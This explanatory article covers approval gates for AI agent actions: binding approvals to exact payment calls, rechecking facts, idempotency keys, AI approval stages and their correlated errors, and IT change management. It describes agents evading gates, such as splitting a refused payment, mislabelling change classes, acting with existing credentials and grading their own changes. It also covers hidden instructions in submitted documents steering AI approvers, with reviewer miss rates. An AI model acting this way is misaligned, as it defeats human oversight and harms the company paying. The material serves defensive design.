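The workflow still has to make the right payment after an approval arrives before the deadline. Suppose the finance manager approves the Kessler payment at 4 p.m. on Friday 9 October, after the supplier-records team has phoned Kessler and confirmed the new account. The bank's 3 p.m. cut-off has passed, so the workflow holds the payment until Monday.

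By the time the approved action runs, somebody may have edited the saved amount or account, or the agent may have planned again and written a new call. Even if the call is the same, the facts behind it may have changed, for example because Kessler has withdrawn the invoice.

If the application only tells the model that finance has approved and lets it continue, the agent plans again and writes the payment call a second time, possibly with a different value. In the Copilot Studio expense exercise, "Execute Agent" starts a new session after the decision. If the agent made a payment in that session, it would use a call the manager had not seen.

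Pan and Hou avoid this by resuming from the saved call. Their snapshot also holds the "resolved entities", presumably the specific records the parameters refer to. Suppose `paySupplier` took only a supplier number and an invoice number, and looked up the bank account when it ran. Monday's call would look identical to Friday's even if someone had changed the account on Sunday. The saved action therefore has to include the account number.

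### Approving a description or a call

If the manager approves the sentence "Pay Kessler's invoice, due this week", she approves a description that fits a payment to either the old account or the new one. If she approves the function call itself, her decision covers only that function with those specific values.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval is bound to the exact action that executes. European payment rules already apply the second condition to people who pay remotely. The code a payer enters must be linked to the amount and payee she sees, and changing either invalidates the code. A company needs to link an approval to more than the amount and payee, because a code tied only to those would still be valid if the agent's call paid a different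 invoice from the same supplier for the same amount.

### Storing the call and running only what matches

A company can tie the decision to the call in four steps:

1. Before it notifies the manager, the application saves the complete call where the agent can't change it.
2. It computes a hash of the call, a short value that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. It builds the approval page from the saved call and stores the hash with the manager's decision.
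4. Just before the payment, it computes the hash of the call it is about to run. It pays only if the two hashes match and the approval is unexpired and unused.

The same payment must always produce the same hash, so the application first writes the call in a fixed form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces:

```
{"account":"NEW-4471","amount":18400,"function":"paySupplier","invoiceId":"INV-7715","payDate":"2026-10-09","supplierId":"S-2093"}
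```

Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard for this form and the hash function SHA-256. A hash alone offers little protection if the agent can write to the database, because the agent could replace both the call and the hash. In their design, a gateway on a separate machine stores the call, and the approver's phone signs the hash with a key that the agent can't reach. The Internet-Draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) also specifies a person's signature over the exact action.

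Some systems send the paused request to the client, which returns it with the answer. In a demonstration by the Agentic AI Foundation, the server protects the request with an HMAC, a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The server can then detect changes to the request, but it still needs its own record to detect when someone sends the same request twice.

The approved call contains the payment date 9 October, so delaying payment to Monday, 12 October, means the new call doesn't match the approval. The company could ask the manager again, or the original request could have asked her to approve payment on any date up to 13 October. Kodathala and colleagues allow such exceptions if the signed approval names the field that can change and limits its value, while every other value stays fixed.

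Agent frameworks don't necessarily enforce any of this. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the guide to pausing a LangGraph workflow, includes an email example in which the answer that resumes the workflow can also replace the recipient, subject and text. This lets the approver correct a mistake, but an application that passes on her answer could also change the email without her knowledge. Kodathala and colleagues found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure this.

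### What Bedrock's invocationId ties together

In Amazon Bedrock Agents, the `invocationId` only links a result to the agent's proposal. According to AWS's *SessionState*, it refers to "the invocation of an action", and the definition doesn't include parameters, approval or single use.

The identifier can't show that the manager approved the payment or that the application paid the approved amount. If the application paid $1,840 by mistake and reported success, the identifier would still match. The application's own record of each decision must therefore also include the hash of the call and whether the call has already run.

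### An invoice cancelled over the weekend

On Saturday, Kessler notices that it has billed the same delivery twice and cancels INV-7715. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the workflow loads the payment. The hash matches, and the approval hasn't expired or been used. Unless the workflow rechecks the invoice, it will pay $18,400 on a cancelled bill.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault: software checks a fact, the fact changes, and the software acts on the old one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a similar case in which a company approves an invoice and then blocks the supplier. The workflow should test the facts again immediately before it pays:

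| Condition on Monday | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|
| The invoice is still open | Drop the payment and tell the clerk |
| Nobody has paid the invoice another way | Drop the payment and tell the clerk |
| The invoice amount is still $18,400 | Ask for a new approval |
| The supplier's record still shows account NEW-4471 | Ask for a new approval and show the change |
| The company hasn't blocked the supplier | Stop, and ask again only if the company lifts the block |
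| The approval is unexpired and nobody has withdrawn it | Ask for a new approval |
| The manager still has authority over payments of this size | Ask someone who has it |
| The bank is reachable and the balance is sufficient | Try again until the approval expires |

The payment needs a new approval when a fact the manager relied on has changed but the payment might still be right. If the invoice has been cancelled, there is nothing left to decide, and sending the payment back to her would only risk a careless approval. If the bank was unreachable, her reasons for approving the payment haven't changed, so the old approval can stand, provided the workflow has confirmed that the bank never received the first attempt.

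EffectMatch, a stricter system built by Zhang and colleagues, ties each approval to a particular version of the task's state and plan. A change to either invalidates the approval. This catches changes that nobody thought to list, but if the state included Kessler's whole record, correcting a typo in its postal address would cancel the approval. For most payments, a list of relevant fields is more practical, though the list may be incomplete.

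A short gap remains between the last check and the payment. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes replacing a risky pair of tools with a single tool that checks and acts, so that the model doesn't spend time reasoning between the two steps. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that combining this with two other defences reduced the share of agent runs with such faults from 12% to 8%. For an invoice, the accounting database can provide better protection with a single operation that changes the status from "open" to "paying" and fails if the status is no longer "open". Anyone who then tries to cancel the invoice sees that a payment is under way.

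Even the exact approved call can make changes the manager didn't approve. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, marking an invoice as paid also triggers a database rule that creates a notification. EffectMatch compares all the resulting changes with the approved ones before saving anything. The researchers introduced errors into 12 business tasks, which produced 117 runs with a wrong result. A simpler workflow, which discarded changes only when a tool reported an error, saved all 117. EffectMatch saved none of them and completed all 36 error-free runs. With a bank transfer, however, such a system may detect a wrong result only after the money has left, and can then only stop the steps that follow.

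### When the same code runs twice

Resuming a workflow can repeat work that came before the approval. LangGraph divides a workflow into nodes, and after an interrupt it reruns the interrupted node from the beginning. If a node creates a payment record and then asks for approval, it creates a second record when the manager responds. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer describes this happening to code meant to run once. LangChain recommends moving such code after the interrupt or into a separate node.

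Strands Agents also reruns the interrupted hook or tool. A hook that runs after a group of tool calls can run once when the agent pauses and again when it resumes. If that hook emails the clerk a list of completed payments, she may receive two emails.

In LangGraph, a restart can also attach an answer to the wrong question. When a node asks several questions, LangGraph matches the answers to them by position. Suppose a node reads the list of due invoices and asks about each in turn. The electricity bill is first and the Kessler invoice is second. The manager approves the electricity bill, but someone cancels it before the node restarts, so the Kessler invoice is now first. Her "yes" then applies to the Kessler payment, which she hasn't seen. Saving the list before the first question prevents this.

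Two answers can also start the same payment twice. The manager might double-click, or answer in Teams after a colleague has answered the escalated request. The workflow can guard against this by changing the approval from "approved" to "used" in one database operation, which succeeds only for the first answer. Zhang and colleagues do this before the first step that has an effect. If the program then crashes, the approval stays used and the payment may be missing, but a clerk can investigate a missing payment more easily than she can recover a second $18,400 from Kessler.

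### Idempotency keys

Suppose the workflow sends the payment to the bank and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may or may not have paid. If the workflow tries again, Kessler may be paid twice, for a total of $36,800.

An idempotency key lets the bank recognise the second attempt. The workflow creates the key once, for example `INV-7715-payment-1`, saves it with the pending action and sends it with every attempt. The bank stores the key with the result. When it receives the same key again, it returns the first result without paying again. This makes the payment idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

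The bank has to support such keys, and it may delete them after some time. The key also has to stay the same across attempts. If the code creates a random key each time it runs, a restarted node sends a new one and the bank pays twice. The key doesn't help if the agent proposes the invoice again a week later under a new key, `INV-7715-payment-2`, so the check for an existing payment has to catch that.

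If the bank doesn't support keys, the workflow should mark the outcome as unknown and look up the payment before anyone sends another. Zhang and colleagues treat any later retry as a new action that needs its own approval. This seems right when nobody knows whether the first payment went through, but with a reliable key, a company could reasonably let the workflow repeat the request under the original approval because the bank won't pay twice.

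### Whose permissions the payment uses

The agent's login from Thursday has probably expired by Monday. Saving a long-lived credential with the pending action would avoid this problem, but anyone who could read the saved record could then use the credential. It is safer to save only the call and get a new credential when the payment runs.

The company also has to choose whose rights the payment uses:

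| Rights | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent's | If the agent can use them directly, it can pay without approval |
| The clerk's | They may not cover $18,400, and they end when the clerk leaves |
| The finance manager's | One "yes" may give the agent access to everything she can do |

A separate account for the payment step avoids these problems if it can pay only from approved records and the agent can't use it. The workflow then checks the clerk's and the manager's authority without using their logins. Microsoft similarly distinguishes between whether an agent has permission to call a payment system and whether it should make a particular payment under the company's rules.

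*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) limits a chain of delegating agents to the tools that every agent in the chain may use. An agent that can only read invoices therefore can't pay one, even if a more powerful agent asks it to.

If the clerk leaves the company on Friday evening, it still owes Kessler any genuine debt, so the payment can go ahead and a colleague should get the confirmation. If the pending action is instead an order for the clerk's new laptop, the workflow should drop it.

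### What the agent learns from a rejection

The workflow should tell the agent that a rejected action didn't run. Strands Agents returns an error for the cancelled call, with a message the developer can write. According to *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*, Microsoft's framework records that the tool "was rejected", and the model's response depends partly on its prompt. Pan and Hou also return the approver's reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

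Telling the agent why an action was refused can help it stop, but it can also help it find a way around the refusal. If the message is "Refused: payments above $10,000 need confirmation from the supplier", the model might propose two payments of $9,200. Neither would need approval under the invented company's simple rule, and Kessler would receive the full $18,400. "Finance has refused any payment of INV-7715 until Kessler confirms its account" is a better message, but the model may still try something else, so the gate has to catch the new proposal.

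The approval rule should therefore cover an action's effect, whichever tool the agent uses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval for emails to outsiders. An agent could send the same details in a calendar invitation without approval. If the company instead requires approval for anything that transmits information outside, the email and the invitation both go to the same approver. Likewise, a rule for supplier payments should cover the refund tool and add up all payments for the same invoice. The rule should also apply when agents delegate actions. Under the policy algebra, if any agent in a chain needs approval for an action, the whole chain needs it.

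The company should store a refusal under the supplier and invoice number, and show it to the manager whenever the agent proposes to pay that invoice again. The exact hash that protects an approval is poorly suited to recording refusals, because if the agent changes the amount by even one cent, the hash no longer matches the refused call and the proposal looks new.

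## AI models as approvers

Most requests that reach the finance manager are routine, and a company may not want her to read them all. In Copilot Studio, an AI stage lets a language model decide in her place.

### What goes into an AI stage

The maker writes instructions, adds the documents, images or text the model needs, and picks a model. For each request, the model returns "approve" or "reject" with a written rationale. In Microsoft's expense exercise, the model receives the employee's entries, the receipt and the company's expense policy. It must reject a claim if the date is outside the policy's effective period, the policy doesn't allow the category, the receipt is missing or incomplete, or the claim exceeds a limit.

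Some of those limits are monthly, but the stage receives only one claim at a time. If an employee claimed ten dinners of €290 in a month, the model could not detect it. The flow would have to add up her earlier claims and pass the total to the stage as another input.

Microsoft gives conflicting advice on which model to pick. In its guide to multistage approvals, it recommends o3, a reasoning model, over GPT-4.1. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* calls GPT-4.1 "typically ideal" and says o3 is slower but may handle complex logic better. Makers can test both models on past claims in the stage's test pane. If they later import the flow into another environment, they have to rebuild the approval there by hand, so they should repeat the tests.

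Microsoft planned to make AI stages generally available on 28 October 2025, then postponed the release without setting a new date.

### When the model reaches no decision

If the model can't decide, the stage returns "Analysis failed", and by default the request moves on as if the model had approved it. Microsoft gives the example of a $400 expense when the instructions say to approve anything below $500 and reject anything above $300. Missing information can also cause this failure.

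This default helps a dishonest employee, because a failed analysis can help her as much as an approval from the model. Microsoft warns that the analysis is more likely to fail on blurry images, password-protected files and corrupted documents. If she attaches a password-protected receipt to a small claim, the AI stage could fail to reach a decision and the claim could still be approved. If the company runs out of Copilot Credits, which pay for the AI stage, the approval stalls instead.

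Microsoft doesn't specify what happens when the last stage is an AI stage that doesn't reach a decision. Inogic's training-request example has only an AI stage, after which the flow marks the request "Approved" or "Rejected". Inogic doesn't describe a third result, and Microsoft's connector reference doesn't list the possible outcomes. If a maker builds the next step as "if rejected, refuse; otherwise, approve", an undecided request could be approved.

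A maker can give a test stage the contradictory $300 and $500 rules, submit a $400 expense and check which outcome the flow receives. If it is "approved", the usual check before a payment won't stop an undecided claim, so the maker has to send such claims to a person.

### Who decides in Microsoft's expense example

Microsoft's four-stage expense approval sends only claims above $5,000 to people. With the default settings, these are the possible paths up to the manager:

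| Claim | Result of AI screening | What happens next | Who has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Approve | The condition ends the process as approved | A model alone |
| $400 | No decision | The condition ends the process as approved | Nobody |
| $6,000 | Approve or no decision | The claim goes to the manager | Nobody finally |
| Any amount | Reject | The process ends as rejected | A model alone |

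If the later AI budget check fails to decide, the claim still goes to the finance department, so the default does less harm there. The case in the last row is a risk for honest employees, because a model that misreads a receipt can reject a valid claim and no human reviews it afterwards.

Microsoft advises companies to make sure that sensitive approvals, including financial transactions, reach a human stage. The expense example contains two human stages, but a $400 claim reaches neither. In its FAQ, Microsoft says the system wasn't designed for decisions that affect finances, such as insurance claims and loans, but also lists expenses, purchase orders and invoices among the intended uses. Microsoft may mean that the system is suitable for routine spending under clear rules, but not for decisions that need judgment.

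The Kessler payment shows why that line is hard to draw. The checks in the FAQ's invoice example are matching the amount to a purchase order and confirming that the documents are there. The Kessler invoice would pass both, but the danger lay in the new bank account.

### Whether the manager sees the model's reasons

In the expense exercise, the request sent to the manager contains the employee's name, the amount and the reason for the expense, but not the model's rationale. As far as Microsoft documents, the rationale appears only in the history of completed approvals.

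A maker has no obvious way to add the model's rationale to the request, because a manual stage takes its inputs from earlier steps in the flow, while the AI stage runs inside the approval itself. The maker could instead run the model as a separate prompt before the approval and map its answer to one of the manual stage's inputs.

Seeing a favourable rationale before she forms her own view may make the manager less careful, so it isn't clear that she should see it first. She needs to know if the model failed to decide, but by default, approved and undecided claims look the same to her. The maker could send undecided claims to a separate manual stage with a title such as "The model could not decide", but would have to assign someone else to it, because a multistage approval fails if one person appears in two stages.

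### The case for a model approver

Microsoft argues in a post last updated in December 2025 that AI approvals take seconds instead of days, continue outside business hours and leave finance staff more time for work such as forecasting. Faster invoice approvals can also earn early-payment discounts. Microsoft adds that the AI makes fewer errors because it "follows your rules exactly", but gives no measurements. In its FAQ, however, Microsoft warns of wrong decisions and inconsistent outcomes on similar requests.

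Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command hidden among routine ones provides better evidence for consistency. In 800 of the 1,053 sessions, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked a command that the tester had approved, while testers refused a command that the reviewer had allowed only 6 times. The reviewer's blocking rate also stayed flat during long sessions, while the testers' refusals fell.

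Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

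### How often models approve bad requests

A model's error rate depends heavily on what it has to detect. Anthropic's earlier tests of the Claude Code reviewer used 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a harder test, in which three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 code changes written by agents. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

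| Reviewer and test | Bad cases accepted | Good cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reviewer, agent exceeded its instructions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code reviewer, artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Opus 5.5 at high effort, code changes | 45% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5 at medium effort, code changes | 64% | 20% |
| Haiku 5.5 at low effort, code changes | 78% | 6% |

The 0.4% in the first two rows comes from the same set of ordinary actions.

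Opus at high effort was the best of the nine combinations of model and effort. It cost about $0.12 a review, far less than a few minutes of a manager's time. But the improvement would be modest. If one in six incoming changes were wrong, 83.3% would be correct before Opus's review, and 91.2% of the accepted changes would be correct after it.

The true error rates may be lower than the table suggests. A model rechecked the cases and flagged 32 of the 55 wrong changes because the task may not have required what the stricter test checked for, so some of the reviewers' approvals may have been right. Without those 32, the sample is too small to confirm that higher effort reduces wrong approvals. Code changes also differ from invoices, though both can look correct and still be wrong.

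Models approved every change for which they skipped their thinking step, so some approvals involved almost no checking. The two smaller models gave 15 malformed verdicts in 540 reviews. Shen and colleagues counted these as not accepted, whereas Copilot Studio approves by default when an AI stage is undecided.

In the missed cases Anthropic examined, the Claude Code reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A model reviewing the Kessler payment could similarly mistake the clerk's instruction to pay everything due that week for consent to that payment.

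### Documents from the person who wants the money

An AI model that approves payments has to read documents supplied by the people who want the money, such as an employee's receipt or a supplier's invoice. Microsoft warns that documents can contain hidden instructions that override those written by the person who set up the approval. Its content-safety service checks for such attacks, but Microsoft doesn't claim it catches them all.

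Claude Code's reviewer avoids much of this risk because it isn't given the files and web pages the agent has processed. A model that approves expenses needs the receipt, because the receipt is the evidence. A company can reduce the model's reliance on the document by also giving it facts from the company's own records, such as the card transaction or the supplier's payment history.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to measure how well coding agents resist hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with an automated reviewer turned on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar reviewer, about 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. These results include the agent's own resistance, so they don't show how well a reviewer would do alone. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a fraudster who can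 keep submitting claims to the same approver can adapt to it.

Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. A company that tunes its AI stage on known bad claims should also keep some aside for the final test. That test needs many bad claims, because a model that catches all 100 bad claims in a test could still plausibly miss up to 3% in use.

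### Shared tastes and shared mistakes

The agent that prepares a request and the AI stage that judges it may use the same model, which raises the question of whether a model favours its own writing. The evidence is mixed:

- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists even when judges follow explicit criteria. On coding tasks, its measure of self-preference, where 1 means no bias, was 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own.
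- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier studies confused bias with quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weaker model's may simply be right.
- *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the names on security plans written by four models and found no overall preference for plans carrying the judge's own name. This tested the effect of the label, not of the writing style.
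- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable premium for a model's own text, but a taste for model-written text that models have in common.

If models share such a preference, choosing an approver from another vendor won't remove it. An agent's well-written case for a payment could still influence the model that judges it. Leaving the agent's explanation out of the AI stage's inputs, as Claude Code does, avoids this problem.

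A second model also adds less protection than a company might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

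Suppose two AI stages must both approve a request, and each wrongly approves 10% of bad ones. If their errors were independent, both would approve 0.1² = 1% of bad requests. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would approve 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%.

When models' errors are correlated, adding more models increases the evidence more slowly than the number of models. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The researchers also tested ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. Their average error correlation was 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

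*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In the 2026 experiment, however, changing the vendor made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different vendors and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was 0.07 between leading models and small ones, but the small models were correct only about two-thirds of the time, so requiring their agreement for approval would block many good requests.

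Adding a second automated judge of a different type may still leave many of the first one's errors uncaught. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the errors that one decision model made with high confidence.

### Fixed rules around the model

AWS advises using fixed rules to grade an action's risk. A model can contribute a rating, but the rules determine the final grade. For payments, a company could let the model send extra requests to a person but never release one that the rules hold. For example, if a supplier's account has changed in the past 30 days, the payment goes to the finance manager even if the model doesn't flag it.

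In Copilot Studio, a condition after the AI stage can apply this rule. The condition should test the account number from the supplier's record, because hidden text in the invoice could change the number if a model extracts it from there.

Some decisions don't need a model. Inogic's AI stage approves a training request if the cost is at most $1,000, the course starts after the purchase date and all the required details are present. A few comparisons in the flow would give the same answer every time, and persuasive wording in a request couldn't change it. A model is more useful for judging whether a receipt supports the employee's stated reason, which is hard to express as a fixed rule.

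### Ten thousand requests with a hundred bad ones

Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are bad. A model screens them all and wrongly passes 10 of the bad ones. As in Microsoft's example, passed requests below a set amount go through without a reviewer. If 80% of both good and bad requests are below that amount, the company accepts 8 bad requests without human review. The other 2 reach a reviewer, who rejects one. Nine bad requests therefore get through, compared with 50 if people reviewed every request without the model and caught half of the bad ones.

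If *m* is the share of bad requests that the model passes, *s* the share below the threshold and *h* the share that human reviewers miss, the number that pass is

100 × *m* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *h*) = 100 × 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 9

The reviewers' workload also falls. If the model wrongly rejects 2% of the 9,900 good requests, people review about 1,940 requests instead of 10,000. But no one reviews the 198 good requests the model rejects unless the company allows appeals.

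The result depends mostly on *m*. If the model passed 45% of bad requests, as Opus did with code changes, about 40 would get through, only slightly fewer than with people alone. The reviewer's accuracy matters less because she sees so few bad requests. If she missed both that reached her, perhaps because they were hard to spot, the number getting through would rise only from 9 to 10.

So far, the bad requests have been spread across all amounts, as honest mistakes might be. A fraudster can choose the amount and write the documents. Suppose the fraudsters' documents steer the model into passing 60 of the 100 bad requests:

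| What the submitters do | Bad requests the model passes | Bad requests below the threshold | Bad requests that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 10 | 80% | 9 |
| Stay below the threshold | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Steer the model | 60 | 80% | 54 |
| Steer the model and stay below the threshold | 60 | 100% | 60 |

Staying below the threshold changes little while the model works well. Once submitters can steer the model, staying below the threshold removes the only other check, and the company misses more than the 50 bad requests it would miss with people alone. When every bad request is below the threshold, the model has to catch more than half of them to beat the human reviewers.

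A submitter may be able to get a bad claim approved just by revising and resubmitting it. If each new version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Explaining exactly why the model rejected a claim helps honest employees correct mistakes, but it also shows dishonest ones what to change. Once a version passes, the same trick will probably work again because the model is consistent.

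The threshold limits the loss on each claim but not the total. At just under $5,000 each, 60 claims would cost almost $300,000. A fixed rule that totals each employee's or supplier's claims over a month would send the later ones to a person.

The company could also send reviewers a random 10% of the small requests that the model approves. In the last case in the table, that would add about 780 requests to the reviewers' work. On average, 6 of them would be bad, and the reviewers would catch 3. This would prevent little of the loss directly, but three receipts with the same hidden text could be enough to expose the trick.

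## Using IT change management to approve agent actions

A company's IT department probably already has a process for approving risky actions on the company's own computer systems. IT change management is the practice of planning, approving and recording changes to those systems. It is much older than AI agents, and a company could send an agent's proposals through it instead of building a new approval step.

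### Change requests, boards and freezes

A change request describes a proposed change, including which systems it affects, when it will happen, how to carry it out and how to undo it. It also has a risk rating, which can determine who must approve it. In an older release of ServiceNow, moderate-risk and high-risk requests went to the change advisory board, a group from outside the team proposing the change. The manager of the team doing the work could approve low-risk requests.

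A freeze is a period, such as the end of the year, when a company avoids routine changes. ServiceNow calls this a "blackout window" and also lets companies define maintenance windows, the times when changes should happen (*Create blackout and maintenance schedules in Change Management*).

There are three classes of change. ServiceNow's *Change types* (10 September 2026) describes them as follows:

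| Class | Used for | Who approves each change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Low-risk, repeatable changes with a record of success | Nobody, because the company approved the procedure in advance | Routine renewal of a security certificate |
| Normal | Everything else | Colleagues or technical experts, then the board | Planned upgrade of a production database server |
| Emergency | Urgent repairs and security patches | The board's approval group, with no peer review first | Patch for a flaw that attackers are already using |

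Salesforce uses the same three classes in its own IT product, according to Salesforce's *Discover the Change Request Management Lifecycle*.

An agent that can choose the class of its change request can control how much review the request gets. It could label a restart as an emergency to avoid peer review, or as standard to avoid approval altogether. According to *Agentic AI in change management*, ServiceNow's agents can help create requests of all three classes. Fixed rules should therefore determine both the class and the approver.

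### A database restart from creation to closure

Suppose an operations agent monitors a shop's production databases, the ones that serve real customers. On Monday it notices that the orders database uses more memory every day and will run out in about a week. It proposes a restart, which will take the shop offline for two minutes. The company hasn't approved such restarts in advance and there is no emergency yet, so this is a normal change. ServiceNow's *State model and transitions* (March 2026) lists the states it passes through:

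1. New: the agent fills in the request, with the database, the reason, the planned time and the plans for carrying out and undoing the restart.
2. Assess: the database team reviews the technical details.
3. Authorize: change managers and the board schedule the restart and give final approval.
4. Scheduled: the request waits for the planned start, say 2 a.m. on Sunday.
5. Implement: the restart takes place.
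6. Review: the requester determines whether the change succeeded.
7. Closed: no work remains.

A rejection returns the request to "New". The submitter can also return it there, for example after noticing that a second database runs on the same server. This restarts the process and cancels any pending approvals, so nobody approves the old, incomplete version.

The two approvals don't always come from two people. In the older release, ServiceNow skipped "Authorize" if the team's manager had already approved a low-risk request in "Assess".

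The request stays in "Assess" and "Authorize" until people approve it, and in "Scheduled" until the planned time. But these states delay only the record. To delay the restart as well, the company has to link it to the request, for example with a flow that starts when the request reaches "Implement". The flow would check that the request names this database, that the planned window is open and that the restart hasn't already run. It would then restart the database with credentials the agent doesn't have.

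ServiceNow doesn't describe supervised execution as checking for an approved change request, so it probably doesn't make this connection.

### An agent that already has credentials

If the agent has an administrator's login to the database server, it can restart the database without creating a change request, and change management won't stop it. ServiceNow may detect the unapproved change afterwards. If it does, it creates an emergency request marked as unauthorised, which someone can then approve or reject, according to ServiceNow's *Unauthorized change request*. Rejecting the request doesn't recover the two minutes of sales lost during the restart.

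Detection also has gaps. In an older version of the same page, ServiceNow says it creates these requests only for items that belong to a mapped application service. An administrator can turn the feature off, according to ServiceNow's *Disable the creation of an unauthorized change request*. A restart may leave the recorded configuration unchanged, so there might be nothing to detect.

When an item changes, ServiceNow checks whether it belongs to an open change request. The most serious gap is that this check, as described, doesn't compare the change with the plan in the request. If the agent had an open request to restart the orders database but altered the database's settings instead, ServiceNow might treat the alteration as authorised.

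Freezes have a similar weakness. ServiceNow's conflict detection compares a request's dates with blackout and maintenance windows and displays any conflicts. ServiceNow says it also checks related systems above and below the one named in the request. *HOWTO*, a guide from the hospital group Partners HealthCare, tells staff to discuss a conflict with the system's owner and adds that ServiceNow doesn't prevent them from going ahead. Software that creates requests automatically may not check for conflicts. In the deployment tool described in CloudBees' *Manage ServiceNow change requests*, the check for blackout windows is off by default.

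If a change freeze must apply to an agent, the workflow that restarts the server should enforce it by blocking restarts during the blackout window. This works only if the agent has no other login to the server.

### What carries over to agents

Change management already provides several things that a new approval step would need. Each change request lists the people responsible, so the database team doesn't have to work out who owns a database restart. Changes rated high-risk go to more reviewers, and teams can schedule changes so that a two-minute outage doesn't fall on Monday morning.

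The plan for undoing a change, which ServiceNow calls a backout plan, is especially useful. Nobody can undo a restart, but the plan can specify what to do if the database doesn't come back, such as switching to a standby copy. Writing the plan may reveal that there is no standby, which is a good reason to postpone the restart. ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection Generate change request plans agentic workflow* describes agents that draft backout plans, test plans and risk analyses with the user. If an agent wrote both the proposal and the backout plan, the database team should test the plan, because both could contain the same wrong assumption.

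The forms fit agents less well, because they assume a person does the work. ServiceNow's *Create a change request* tells users to enter the actual start and end times by hand as the assignee begins and finishes. An agent restarting a database could enter any times, so the flow should record them instead. The "Review" state is a bigger problem, because an agent that is the requester decides whether its own change succeeded. To prevent this, a company can name a person on the database team as the requester, or close the request only when monitoring shows that the database is answering queries.

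Boards also expect few requests. Suppose a company's agents propose 40 normal changes every working day and its board meets for two hours every two weeks. The board would face 400 requests at each meeting, with 18 seconds for each request. It could approve them in bulk, which would add little protection, or let the agents wait for months.

Change management also requires a complete plan before approval. At Stanford University IT, approvers can't edit a request and must reject it if anything needs adjusting. This works for a restart, which is a single known command, but not for an agent that decides each step after seeing the result of the last one. If the database fails to start on Sunday, the agent might delete a log file to free space and then change a memory setting, neither of which is in the approved plan. The company can limit the agent to the steps in the plan and the backout plan,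 and have it call a person if those fail. That makes the agent less useful for diagnosing faults at 2 a.m., but it can still investigate with read-only tools and propose the next change.

### Approving a class of actions in advance

Standard changes can help handle larger volumes. According to ServiceNow's *Propose a standard change template*, a technician who often makes the same change can propose a template for it, which the change management team reviews once. Later changes that follow the template skip "Assess" and "Authorize". ServiceNow also has an agent that drafts template proposals from similar past requests. The team's review matters more for these proposals because an agent may be proposing a template that lets other agents' changes skip review.

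Stanford University IT allows such templates only for changes that are repeatable without deviation and have gone through the normal process at least three to five times without problems. Only certain details may vary, such as a server name or patch version.

Five successful runs are weak statistical evidence on their own. A procedure that fails 45% of the time would still pass five runs in a row about one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 successful runs in a row. Stanford's test makes sense because its technicians also understand the procedure and repeat the same steps. An agent that writes new commands each time isn't repeating one procedure, so five successes wouldn't count as five runs of it. The template should therefore cover a fixed script, and the agent should choose only when to run it and on which permitted server.

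AWS describes the equivalent for agents as a "persistent trust grant", in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and matching actions then run without further approval. As with trusted tools in Strands Agents, AWS wants each grant kept narrow, and the riskiest operations excluded or regularly reconfirmed. It also wants a record of the grants and a way to revoke them. It warns against "wildcard" grants, which approve every future operation of one type whatever its parameters, because they effectively remove human oversight of those operations.

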